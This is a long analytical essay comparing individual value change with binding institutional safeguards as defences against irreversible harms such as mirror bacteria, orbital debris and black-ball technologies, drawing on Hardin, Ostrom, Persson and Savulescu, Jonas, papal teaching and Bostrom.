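# Individual conversion and institutional safeguards against irreversible technological harm

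## The two remedies and what makes a threshold irreversible

Some technologies can do irreparable harm, and people who study them disagree about how to prevent it. One camp holds that containment will fail until the people who build and use a technology change their values. The other relies on treaties, inspections and rules with penalties, because these can constrain even people whose values have not changed. People have had this dispute over nuclear weapons, germ research and industrial chemicals, and since 2023 over artificial intelligence.

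Around 2018 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute began working towards a "mirror cell", a synthetic cell whose molecules are the left-right reverse of those in known life. They hoped, among other things, for medicines that the body would not break down. Then they learned that a mirror bacterium could infect people and spread through the environment with little to stop it, because immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by molecular shape. Nobody had ordered them to stop, but Adamala and Glass write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds, and that research to develop mirror life should not continue unless compelling new evidence shows the risk to be acceptable.

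The second episode took place at the U.S. Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Fort Detrick, Maryland. An American laboratory that handles the most dangerous pathogens needs a registration under the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) can take away whether or not the laboratory's researchers agree. The CDC suspended the institute's registration in July 2019, after an inspection in June. The faults included lapsed recertification training, a failure to follow local procedures and a substandard system for decontaminating wastewater, according to *Army Biowarfare Lab Tests Ebola and Plague Failed Safety Inspection* (2019). Staff were working on plague and tularemia when the order came. A CDC spokeswoman quoted in Army Times' *The CDC shut down an Army lab* (2019) said the suspension would last until the institute corrected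 the deficiencies. The CDC lifted part of the suspension that November and the rest on 27 March 2020, according to the U.S. Army (2020).

Each episode also has a limit. Adamala's refusal binds only her. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* reports that she would like a worldwide treaty against mirror cells but thinks one is unlikely. The CDC's order covered only the organisms on an official list, so the institute's work on the new coronavirus, which was not listed, continued throughout.

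### Value change and binding safeguards

Value change means any remedy that works by altering what individuals care about or feel bound to do. Conversion, the deepest form, changes a person's commitments as a whole, whether the new ones are religious or secular. Moral education works more slowly, usually on the young or on trainees. People who take an oath commit themselves, often in public, to a standard they may already partly hold. A professional norm is an expectation that practitioners share and enforce through reputation rather than law, so a biologist who flouts one may lose collaborators but won't be fined. The most speculative form is moral enhancement, the use of biomedical means to improve people's moral dispositions. The philosopher Thomas Douglas introduced the idea in 2008, and Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have since been among its most vocal supporters.

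Adamala and Glass barely fit the definition, because a fact about immune systems is what first changed their minds. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* likewise reports that several scientists who had once seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal turned against them because of their own analysis. The new evidence presumably gave these scientists a reason to act on a concern for public safety they already had, since someone without that concern could have read the same evidence and continued the work.

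A binding safeguard is a rule, audit or treaty that applies whether or not the person bound agrees with it, and that carries a consequence for breach. The simplest example is a licence, which an authority grants and can withdraw, as the CDC did at Fort Detrick. Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, so it deters only people with something to lose, and only where someone remains to bring the claim. A third-party audit is a check of an organisation by an outside body other than its regulator, so the CDC was not conducting one at Fort Detrick. Treaties bind states, and the strong ones include verification, in which members check one another's compliance through inspections, measurements and reporting. Adamala and Glass cite the existing restrictions on live smallpox virus and on nuclear explosions in the environment as precedents for what they want.

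Plenty of arrangements fall in between. How tightly self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry or profession writes and applies to itself, binds its members depends on whether they can ignore the rules without penalty. The same rule can also bind some operators and not others. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's annual report on the space environment, describes a 2023 standard under which a spacecraft must leave the busy low orbits within five years of the end of its mission. The standard is binding for ESA's own projects, but for all other operators it is an example that ESA hopes they will follow.

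### Thresholds that one actor can cross, and thresholds that many cross together

A threshold is irreversible if the harm beyond it cannot be undone on any timescale that matters to those harmed. The definition specifies a timescale because very little is strictly permanent. An ice sheet might eventually regrow, but too late to help a coastal city. Similarly, United Nations University's *Earth System Tipping Points* says that climate changes past a tipping point may be difficult or impossible to reverse on human timescales, even if the original pressure stops.

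At a single-actor threshold, one person, firm or state can cause the irreversible harm alone. In June 1952, for example, the owner of an estate at Maillebois, in north-western France, wanted fewer rabbits on his land, so he obtained a strain of myxoma virus from a culture collection in Lausanne and inoculated two wild rabbits. The virus spread across Western Europe, with some help from people who deliberately carried it to new places, including Britain in 1953. Others tried hard to stop it and failed. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* reports an estimated 99% fall in the United Kingdom's wild rabbits and heavy losses among farmers who bred rabbits for meat and fur. In Spain, myxoma and later a second virus killed so many rabbits that the Iberian lynx had less food, according to *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control*. Myxoma virus is now endemic in many European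 countries, and *Outbreak of an Emerging Recombinant of Myxoma Virus ha‐MYXV* describes a form adapted to hares that emerged in Spain in 2018 and sharply reduced the Iberian hare population.

A cumulative threshold is crossed only by many actions together. Ozone depletion, which a later treaty addressed, was one example, and orbital debris is a current one. ESA (2025) counted about 40,000 tracked objects in orbit, of which some 11,000 were working satellites, and estimated that more than 1.2 million pieces were larger than a centimetre, big enough to cause catastrophic damage. No single launch produced this debris, yet ESA concludes that it would keep growing even if launches stopped today, because break-ups add fragments faster than the atmosphere pulls them down. Runaway growth of this kind, known as Kessler syndrome, would eventually make some orbits unusable. ESA still hopes to prevent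 that by actively removing debris, so the point of no return depends partly on whether anyone pays for the removal.

The boundary between the categories is not perfectly sharp, since one large explosion in orbit can add more fragments than years of careless operation. But the distinction determines how much partial success helps. If nine in ten operators clear their satellites away, the orbits fill more slowly and everyone gains time. But if even one laboratory in ten builds a mirror bacterium, the restraint of the others may have only delayed the harm. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that its creation by any actor could pose a global catastrophic risk.

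### Why learning from mistakes fails at both

Most safety regulation has grown out of accidents. Investigators find out why something failed, and the authorities amend the rules. Bostrom argues in *Existential Risks* that human attitudes to risk developed in the same way, through long experience of recurring wars, droughts and epidemics that humanity as a whole survived. Biological laboratories still depend on learning from accidents. Adamala and Glass cite figures of hundreds of "possible release" events a year, leading to at least one or two detected infections. Artificial organisms that escape are usually too fragile to thrive outside the laboratory, so people can learn from each failure without intolerable harm.

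At a single-actor threshold, the first serious failure may also be the last one anyone can learn from. Kalra and colleagues reject two familiar approaches to governing mirror life. Adaptive governance, which tightens rules as warning signs appear, offers little protection because there are few reliable signs. Reactive governance, which responds once something has gone wrong, comes too late because the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Glass said that none of his co-authors had found a countermeasure they thought effective enough.

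Trial and error also fails with cumulative thresholds, but for a different reason. Each action looks harmless, the damage appears years later, and by then the process may be reinforcing itself. Scientists often cannot say where the threshold is until they have reason to think it has been crossed. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026) cites a 2025 assessment that warming has *likely* exceeded the estimated threshold range for tropical coral reefs, and such findings are rarely much more certain than that.

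The alternative, acting on argument before there is any experience, has its own drawbacks. Adamala and Glass concede that free research produced effective malaria drugs, often by unforeseen routes, and they want work on small mirror molecules to continue. The argument may also be wrong. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. The most direct way to settle this disagreement is to build the organism and see how it fares, which is the act in dispute. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that most experts think a mirror bacterium is still one to three decades away.

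### Free riding and two games

Even people who agree about a danger may not act on it, because they can free ride, which means benefiting from the protection others provide without contributing to it. Suppose two satellite operators share an orbit. Disposing of a dead satellite costs its owner 3 units in fuel and lost service, and makes the orbit safer by an amount worth 2 units to each operator. The first operator's payoffs are then as follows:

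| | Second operator disposes | Second operator abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **First operator disposes** | 1 | −1 |
| **First operator abandons** | 2 | 0 |

The first operator gains one unit by abandoning its satellite, whatever the second does. The second faces the same payoffs, so both abandon their satellites and get 0, when they could have had 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would gain if all cooperated.

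The problem changes if disposal brings no benefit unless both operators do it, in which case it is worth 4 units to each. Disposing together then yields 1 each, disposing alone loses 3, and abandoning yields 0. This is a coordination game, because each operator wants to dispose if it expects the other to. A believable promise to dispose is enough to solve it. In the prisoner's dilemma such a promise achieves nothing, because an operator that believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own.

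Some dangers fit neither game. Kalra and colleagues list reasons someone might build mirror life anyway, including rejecting the scientific warnings or believing the organism can be controlled. Such a person is not free riding, because they see no danger for others to bear. The same report advises the United States to commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are doing so. That advice makes sense if a state gains nothing by having the organism too, in which case the usual logic of an arms race does not apply.

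### What it means for a remedy to work

People who say that a remedy "works" may be claiming any of four things. The weakest is that behaviour changed, and even this can be hard to establish. ESA finds that between 86% and 99% of satellites under 1,000 kg that ended their missions since 2020 flew in orbits that meet the old 25-year disposal limit without any manoeuvre. Large constellations account for much of this because they operate at low altitudes, where drag clears dead satellites away. For satellites over 1,000 kg, the share set to leave in time is 57%. A reader who saw only the figures for the lighter satellites might credit the guideline for compliance that took no effort. That would be a selection effect, in which a rule falsely appears to work because those who accept it would have behaved well anyway.

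A second claim is that the change lasted through new staff, new owners and the fading of whatever alarm produced it. A third is that it reached those least willing. This third claim matters most at a single-actor threshold, where both remedies are weakest. Persuasion tends to reach people who are open to it, and rules can miss people too, including those with authorized access. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* notes that the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the same Fort Detrick institute, as its main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Ivins died before any trial, but if the FBI was right, the attacker was a trained scientist with a licensed workplace.

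The last and strongest claim is that the threshold was avoided, but this alone is poor evidence that a remedy worked. Suppose that without any remedy a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. Ten quiet years would follow about 90% of the time with no remedy and 100% of the time with a perfect one, so a quiet decade favours the perfect remedy over nothing by odds of only 1.1 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 300 years. People can also mistake luck for safety. Attempts to introduce myxoma virus to Europe had failed before it took hold in 1952, so an observer in 1951 could have concluded that such releases were harmless. If crossing the threshold would kill the record-keepers, any surviving records will show that nobody crossed it.

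For this reason, the case for either remedy must rest on indirect evidence, all of it flawed. Mathematical models give clear answers, but these follow from what the modeller assumed people want. Laboratory games use real people, who risk only a few dollars and no lasting harm. Randomised trials of oaths and audits are the best guide to cause and effect, though they mostly measure small, frequent misconduct over short periods. Statistical studies of treaties and industry codes are prone to selection effects, because states and firms choose what to join. Case histories deal with the actual dangers, but historians pick them knowing how they ended, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty or the dissenter. The record of AI companies and governments since 2023 is the most recent evidence and the least settled, and much of it comes from the companies themselves.

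## The arguments for changing people and for binding them

### Hardin's case against conscience

The best-known argument for binding people is in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968). On a pasture open to all, a herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counts as nearly +1, but shares the damage from overgrazing with everyone else, so his loss is only a fraction of −1. Suppose ten herdsmen use the pasture and each extra animal destroys grass worth 3. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.3, while the ten together end up 2 worse off. More generally, if an extra animal does damage *c* and *N* herdsmen share it, adding the animal benefits its owner whenever *c* is less than *N*, and harms the group whenever *c* is more than 1. So the more people share a resource, the more damage an act can do while still benefiting the person who does it. Hardin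 applies the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into the commons instead of taking something out.

Hardin thought appeals for restraint, such as asking the herdsmen to hold back, were worse than useless. In his main example, a society asks people to have fewer children. Those with a conscience comply and the rest don't, so the children of the rest make up a larger share of the next generation. If half of all couples comply and have two children each, the others have three, and every child takes after its parents, the compliant share falls from 50% to 40% in one generation and to about 12% in five. Hardin thought conscience would decline in this way whether children got it from genes or from upbringing. In *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, he imagined himself as God, free to create a species of altruists. He argued that even God could not make altruism persist,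 because random mutations are inevitable. A selfish mutant would presumably do well among neighbours who put others first.

The calculation wrongly assumes that consciences pass only from parent to child. Catholic monasteries have lasted about fifteen centuries by recruiting people born outside them. Conversion spreads in the same way, and it can spread faster than people reproduce. Five generations also take more than a century, and most experts expect a mirror bacterium to be possible well before then.

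Hardin gave a quicker version of the argument in a later essay, where he wrote that a single "nonangel" spoils the commons for everyone. First the nonangel gains by pursuing his own interest. Then some of the angels, seeing that they are losing out, give up their restraint and try to get their share before their competitors do. Among firms or laboratories, this could happen within a few years. Where one actor is enough to cause irreversible harm, the second stage may not be needed, since the nonangel could do the harm before anyone had time to follow.

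Hardin's alternative was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". The coercion can be mild. Hardin points out that cities use meters and fines to make long stays downtown expensive, rather than forbidding parking. Society does forbid bank robbery, and nobody proposes to prevent it by appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. Charges and fines suit a cumulative threshold, where partial restraint helps, but a single-actor threshold needs outright prohibition. People still rob banks every year, so the authorities would have to enforce such a prohibition much better than they enforce the law against bank robbery.

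Hardin's argument is weakest where it relies on agreement. He says people accept compulsory taxes because they recognise that voluntary ones would favour "the conscienceless". A majority must therefore care enough about the common danger to vote for its own restraint, which already takes a modest amount of conscience. Among states, no majority can bind a government that refuses to sign.

### Rules that users make for themselves

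Hardin saw two ways out of the tragedy, private property and coercive laws. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that had taken neither and instead managed a shared resource under their own rules. In the Swiss village of Törbel, herdsmen have shared alpine pastures for centuries under a rule, on record since 1517, that nobody may send more cows up the mountain than he can feed through the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money. At Alanya, on the Turkish coast, fishermen used to fight over the best places to set their nets. After about a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system in which they drew lots for sites each September and then moved along one site a day, so that everyone had a turn at the good ones. If a fisherman took someone else's site, the rightful user would come and complain.

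These rules are binding safeguards because they apply even to members who would like to ignore them. They also don't require members to be angels. Most members kept the rules as long as they saw others keeping them, and monitoring assured them that others were. The villagers had in effect turned a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a coordination game. Hardin also narrowed his own claim in the essay about angels, where he wrote only that an *unmanaged* commons must end in ruin.

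Ostrom listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to meet. Everyone knew who could use the resource and where its boundaries lay, and the rules suited local conditions. Most people bound by the rules could help change them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users, penalties started small and rose for repeated or serious offences, and members could settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Governments respected the users' right to organise, and where the resource was part of a larger system, local bodies worked within larger ones. Ostrom also studied failures, including other fisheries on the Turkish coast, and found that they met fewer of these conditions.

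Several of the conditions are hard to meet when crossing a threshold is irreversible. A small first fine is reasonable when the offence is grazing an extra cow. Alanya's fishermen could experiment for ten years because one season's bad rules did no permanent damage. Nobody can say exactly who might be able to build a mirror bacterium, let alone expect them all to monitor one another daily. Satellite operators are more like Ostrom's villagers, since they are fairly few and can track each other's spacecraft. Ostrom and four colleagues acknowledged the difficulty of scale in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), writing that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but that at the global level there is nowhere to move to.

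### Individual remedies as a distraction

Another obstacle at that scale is that someone may profit from the absence of a rule. In *The i-frame and the s-frame*, the behavioural scientists Chater and Loewenstein (2022) criticise a field in which both had worked for about two decades. They had designed measures to help individuals save more, lose weight or use less energy, often through "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any. They call this focus on individuals the i-frame. In the s-frame, policymakers change the system in which people choose, for instance through taxes and bans.

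Chater and Loewenstein found the results of the individual measures disappointingly modest. More seriously, they argue that such measures draw support away from regulation, and that companies promote them for that reason. Fossil fuel companies have publicised the personal carbon footprint, and producers of plastic waste have sponsored campaigns against littering. From the early 1920s the American motor industry blamed road deaths on individuals, especially pedestrians, and called for better education. Sweden later adopted a policy called Vision Zero, which instead makes the designers of the road system ultimately responsible for safety.

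Some experimental evidence supports the charge. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein found in 2019 that a nudge towards green electricity could reduce people's support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the nudge was likely to achieve.

*Where next for behavioral public policy?* is Chater and Loewenstein's reply to the many commentaries that the journal printed. Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who helped to popularise nudging, had written that a list of 100 reasons why climate reform had stalled could not include the enthusiasm of some behavioural scientists for individual measures. Chater and Loewenstein reply that they never thought it a major cause, and only want their field to be as useful as it can. Zhao and Chen had pointed to a meta-analysis in which one kind of environmental behaviour did not systematically discourage others. Chater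 and Loewenstein accept that helpful spillovers sometimes happen, and say that their experiments were meant to refute the claim that harmful ones never do. Their reply supports a warning that harmful spillovers can happen, but gives no estimate of how often they do.

Richard Thaler, Sunstein's co-author, objected that researchers can test only what officials permit, so the trials may understate what behavioural measures could do. The reply is that the same officials decide what becomes policy. Chater and Loewenstein also cite an analysis of 111 nudge trials covering 22 million people. Effects looked larger when researchers measured a narrow outcome over a short time, which is a reason to doubt any remedy that has been shown to work only in a quick test.

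Johnson and Dana, who were broadly sympathetic, raised the most important objection here: "Poor nudging can waste resources; poor regulation can lay waste to us all." Chater and Loewenstein agree, but add that the worst regulations are those that powerful interests write for themselves. This explains the problem but doesn't solve it, because an industry strong enough to block a good rule may also be strong enough to write a bad one. Once an irreversible threshold has been crossed, it is too late to repeal the bad rule.

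Chater and Loewenstein's argument is weaker evidence against conversion than it first appears. A customer whose supplier switches her to green electricity by default may care no more about the climate than before, so the failure of nudges does not show that changing people's values fails. Chater and Loewenstein also say that reform takes campaigning and political coalitions, and that educated citizens are more likely to vote for wise policies. Several commentators similarly argued that popular movements often force governments to act. The diagnosis also fits some dangers better than others. Oil companies earn a great deal from the activity that a carbon tax would reduce, but no industry yet profits from mirror bacteria.

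### Dispositions too weak for the technology

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that there will be enough willing voters. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups whose members could hurt only those nearby. People therefore care deeply about family and friends but little about strangers, and neglect even their own distant future. They feel responsible for harm they cause, much less for harm they allow, and hardly at all when thousands of others contribute to the same harm. Their sympathy also does not grow with the number of victims.

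These dispositions mattered less when weapons were simple. Persson and Savulescu argue that harming people has always been easier than helping them to the same degree, and that technology widens the gap. Almost any driver could kill several people today, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The book covers both single-actor thresholds, because small groups might obtain weapons of mass destruction, and cumulative ones, because nearly everyone contributes to climate change. Persson and Savulescu accept more surveillance to guard against the weapons. They expect democracies to struggle with climate change, because voters with these dispositions won't elect governments that ask for large sacrifices on behalf of strangers and descendants. If they are right, a majority will never agree to the coercion Hardin proposes.

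They think moral education is too slow, so they call for research into drugs or genetic changes that might strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They concede that this research has barely begun. Some of their early examples were not very encouraging. Oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to increase trust in laboratory games, may mostly increase trust in members of one's own group.

The people who would design and run such a programme need improving as much as anyone else. They would have to decide which dispositions count as better, and a government might well prefer citizens who were merely obedient. Persson and Savulescu admit that nobody can guarantee the programme would be used wisely. But imperfect people have always had to do the improving, and parents and teachers with faults of their own sometimes raise children who are better than themselves.

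That reply is reasonable for a slow, voluntary programme that people can correct as they go. It is much weaker for a compulsory one, and Persson and Savulescu had argued in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008) that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory, since those who most need it are least likely to want it. A compulsory treatment is itself a binding safeguard. It needs officials to enforce it and someone to oversee them, so the most ambitious plan for changing people depends on rules and oversight. Even rare failures of the treatment could do serious harm. If a million people could one day make a dangerous organism, and the treatment made all but one in ten thousand of them safe, a hundred would still be dangerous.

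Other critics question whether human dispositions are as fixed as this. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), point out that people abolished slavery and extended rights to strangers without first changing their biology. They argue that moral concern tends to widen when people are physically secure and to shrink when they feel threatened. On this account, good institutions help to change values and are among the best tools a programme of conversion could use.

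### Duties to people who do not yet exist

The philosopher Hans Jonas came to a similar worry through different reasoning. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that earlier moral philosophers could assume that an act's effects stayed close to the person who did it. The effects of modern technology accumulate, reach distant generations and may be irreversible. Jonas therefore proposed a new duty, to act only in ways compatible with the continuation of genuine human life on earth. He accepted that a person may gamble with his own life for a good enough reason, but held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity. He also argued that forecasts of disaster deserve more weight than forecasts of benefit when the stakes are that high.

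This exposes a gap in Hardin's formula. Most of the people affected by an irreversible harm may not have been born, so they can't belong to the majority that agrees to the coercion. They also can't pay their ancestors to be careful or punish them for being careless. Jonas took a parent's duty to a newborn as his model because that duty holds whether or not the child ever gives anything back. A law can protect future people only if living people already care enough to pass it and keep it, and I find no solution to this problem in the arguments for binding.

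The exception is a law that also protects the living, who may then pass it for their own sake.

Jonas's rule about forecasts gives less guidance when inaction might also be disastrous, for instance if dangerous research could yield an urgently needed drug. Jonas also did not trust private virtue to be enough. He doubted that democracies would accept the necessary sacrifices, and considered whether a well-meaning autocracy might impose them more easily. His critics asked who would keep the autocrat well-meaning, and the same question applies to the directors of a moral enhancement programme.

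### Catholic teaching on conversion and institutions

Several popes have argued that changing people and binding them work only together. In *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987), John Paul II wrote of "structures of sin", arrangements that begin with individuals doing wrong, then become entrenched and lead others to do wrong. He later called for an "ecological conversion", a change of heart about how people treat the natural world. Francis took up the phrase in *Laudato Si'* (2015). He wrote that laws will not curb bad conduct in the long run unless most people are motivated to accept them. But he held that separate good deeds could not solve problems of this size, and called for enforceable international agreements.

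Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, applies this teaching to artificial intelligence. He asks for more effective international institutions, independent checks on technology companies, transparency about their algorithms, and ways for people to seek redress. He writes that invoking ethics in the abstract is not enough without robust legal frameworks and independent oversight. But he also calls regulation alone insufficient, and appeals directly to developers, who in his view bear a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility.

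Leo thinks institutions depend on conversion because people have to want them. He blames the weakness of international bodies partly on their design and partly on a lack of shared will to support and reform them. In his view, structures of sin produce injustice almost automatically, so they require "personal and social conversion". He also thinks a change of heart must take public form. His examples include the Red Cross, the 1951 Refugee Convention and the abolition of slavery, which he describes as a transformation of conscience as well as a legal change.

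He is wary of value change that a few people control. Companies speak of "aligning" AI with human values, but he writes that a more moral AI is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". He wants open discussion of whose ethics the companies are using. Critics of moral enhancement make the same complaint about the people who would run it.

The history of Leo's own Church shows how slowly conversion can work. He says that the Church always affirmed human dignity, yet some of its institutions held slaves, and early modern popes legitimised forms of enslavement. A formal and universal condemnation came only in the nineteenth century. Leo asks pardon for this. Although the Church is devoted to changing people's hearts, it also needed outsiders to check it. Leo credits journalists with a crucial part in exposing abuse within it.

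Irreversibility is also a problem for Leo's account. He writes that goodness requires the "interior conversion necessary to begin anew, even after defeat", but past an irreversible threshold there may be no chance to begin anew. He expects a better society to come from many small and steadfast acts, which would offer little protection once a single actor could cause irreversible harm. He acknowledges that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021 and supported by more than seventy countries, risks remaining largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not agreed to it. He recommends patient negotiation and verifiable guarantees, but has no means of binding a state that refuses both.

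### What argument cannot settle

If values do not change, it is unclear who will write the rules and obey them. Legislators who care little about strangers or descendants have no obvious reason to pass strict laws, and inspectors who share their indifference may not look very hard. Self-interest might still be enough. Törbel's herdsmen needed grass for their own cows, and a government may give up a weapon because it fears the same weapon in other hands. Philosophers can't determine from first principles how often fear and profit have produced rules strong enough to hold, but the history of treaties offers some evidence, including on whether anyone's conscience had to change first.

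Changing some people's values leaves open the question of who will restrain the rest. Hardin's argument holds if even one such person, a "nonangel," exists, and Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument assumes there will probably always be one. How much this matters depends on how many people an appeal to conscience reaches, whether they include the most dangerous, and how long the effect lasts. Researchers have tested such appeals in trials, but mostly on people deciding whether to cheat a little.

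## What simple models say about each remedy

### Counting actors and years

In a simple model, safety depends heavily on the people whom an appeal to conscience misses. Suppose *n* laboratories, firms or states can each cross a single-actor threshold, and each has a chance *q* of doing so in any year, independently of the others. One actor gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *q*, so all of them get through *T* years safely with probability (1 − *q*) raised to the power *nT*, where *nT* is the number of actor-years, or separate chances for something to go wrong.

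Value change lowers *q*, because people who care more about a danger are less likely to cause it. A ban or a licensing rule lowers *n*, because it takes the means to cause harm away from most people who have them. The table gives the chance of ten safe years for invented values of *n* and *q*.

| | *q* = 1% a year | *q* = 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **100 actors** | 0.004% | 37% |
| **5 actors** | 61% | 95% |

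With a hundred actors at 1%, there is almost no chance of safety. Persuading every one of them to be ten times more careful would be a remarkable achievement, but the odds of safety would still be worse than even. A rule that leaves only five able to act does better, but only because it cuts *n* twentyfold in this example, while persuasion cuts *q* tenfold. When *q* is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product *nqT*, the expected number of crossings, so a twentyfold cut in either *n* or *q* has nearly the same effect. Even with both remedies, five careful actors have only a 61% chance of getting through a century.

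Persuasion rarely reaches everyone equally. Suppose 99 of the hundred actors each have a 0.1% chance per year of crossing the threshold, and the last, whom nobody has persuaded, has a 10% chance. The chance of ten safe years is then about 13%. It rises to 35% if the 99 never cross the threshold, or to 37% if instead the holdout's annual risk falls to 0.1%, so the holdout adds about as much risk as the other 99 combined.

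The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If all hundred actors always made the same choice, they would count as one, and even a 1% yearly risk would leave a 90% chance of ten safe years. Rules introduce a different shared risk, because a new government may repeal a licensing law or a war may end inspections, freeing every actor at once. A regime with a 2% yearly chance of collapse has an 82% chance of lasting ten years.

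Suppose that after the regime collapses, all hundred actors regain the ability to cross. The rule alone then gives a 50% chance of ten safe years instead of 61%, and the rule combined with persuasion gives 88% instead of 95%. In decades when the regime collapses, the chance of safety is about 3% if *q* is 1%, and 58% if *q* is 0.1%. Value change therefore also offers protection if the rule fails. It offers less if one event can destroy both, as when a war ends inspections and also convinces scientists that their country needs the weapon.

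### The vulnerable-world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to an extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not keep this secret for long. If a government closed its physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and Bostrom regards that as luck.

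Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

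Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives, one way out of this condition, would do little against a weapon that anyone could make. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would use such a weapon to cause mass destruction, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. Devastation might take one attacker, or a thousand, or a million, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That range covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of the possibilities if they span three orders of magnitude and 5% if they span six.

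Bostrom's estimate is compatible with the table above, though it looks much gloomier. Halving *q* from 0.1% to 0.05% for a hundred actors raises the chance of ten safe years from 37% to 61%. Halving it from 1% barely helps, because disaster remains nearly certain. His estimate averages over many situations, and in most of them the residual is either far too large for halving to help or already too small to cause disaster.

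He is more hopeful where few actors have the power to do harm. When a dangerous technique is new, perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it, and screening applicants more closely could delay its misuse by several years. There are even fewer states, and a technology that rewards striking first would be much less alarming if rival powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

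With cumulative thresholds, the difficulty is that many people may be tempted to do the harmful act. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person who does it a small share of annual income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt that many people. If people became altruistic enough that it took a saving of 2%, the change would protect civilisation only where the saving fell between the old figure and 2%.

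The remaining remedies are policing and global governance. Bostrom describes one form that sufficient policing might take, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Every country would need something similar, because a single state that refused could shelter the attacker. Policing at this level therefore also requires an authority able to compel states.

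Bostrom himself acknowledges that such powers are dangerous. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress everyone else. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way. If so, its capture would be another irreversible threshold, and the risk would accumulate in the same way. A 1% yearly chance of permanent capture comes to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some of the people under it, enlarging the residual it was meant to contain.

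Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until they see a black ball before building any of this, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. He suggests building the capacity early and leaving it mostly unused, and admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". As a safeguard, he proposes designing the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, though he leaves open whether that would work in practice. He declines to say whether the benefits of such powers outweigh their dangers, and claims only that the possibility of a black ball adds a reason in their favour, in proportion to its likelihood.

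Value change matters more to the surveillance plan than Bostrom's verdict on value change suggests. A small group with enormous power would run the surveillance, and he thinks the motives of such groups are worth changing. He also says in a note that a slightly more benevolent public might support stronger governance, even if benevolence alone could not prevent a catastrophe.

### Well-meaning actors who judge separately

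People with good motives can still miscalculate. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use a simple model to show that the danger grows with the number of people who can each make such a mistake.

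In the model, *N* agents can each launch an initiative, and all of them want to do so only if it would benefit everyone. Each agent estimates the initiative's value, possibly too high or too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the initiative is harmful and each agent has a chance *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This is the actor-years formula applied to errors of judgment instead of bad intentions.

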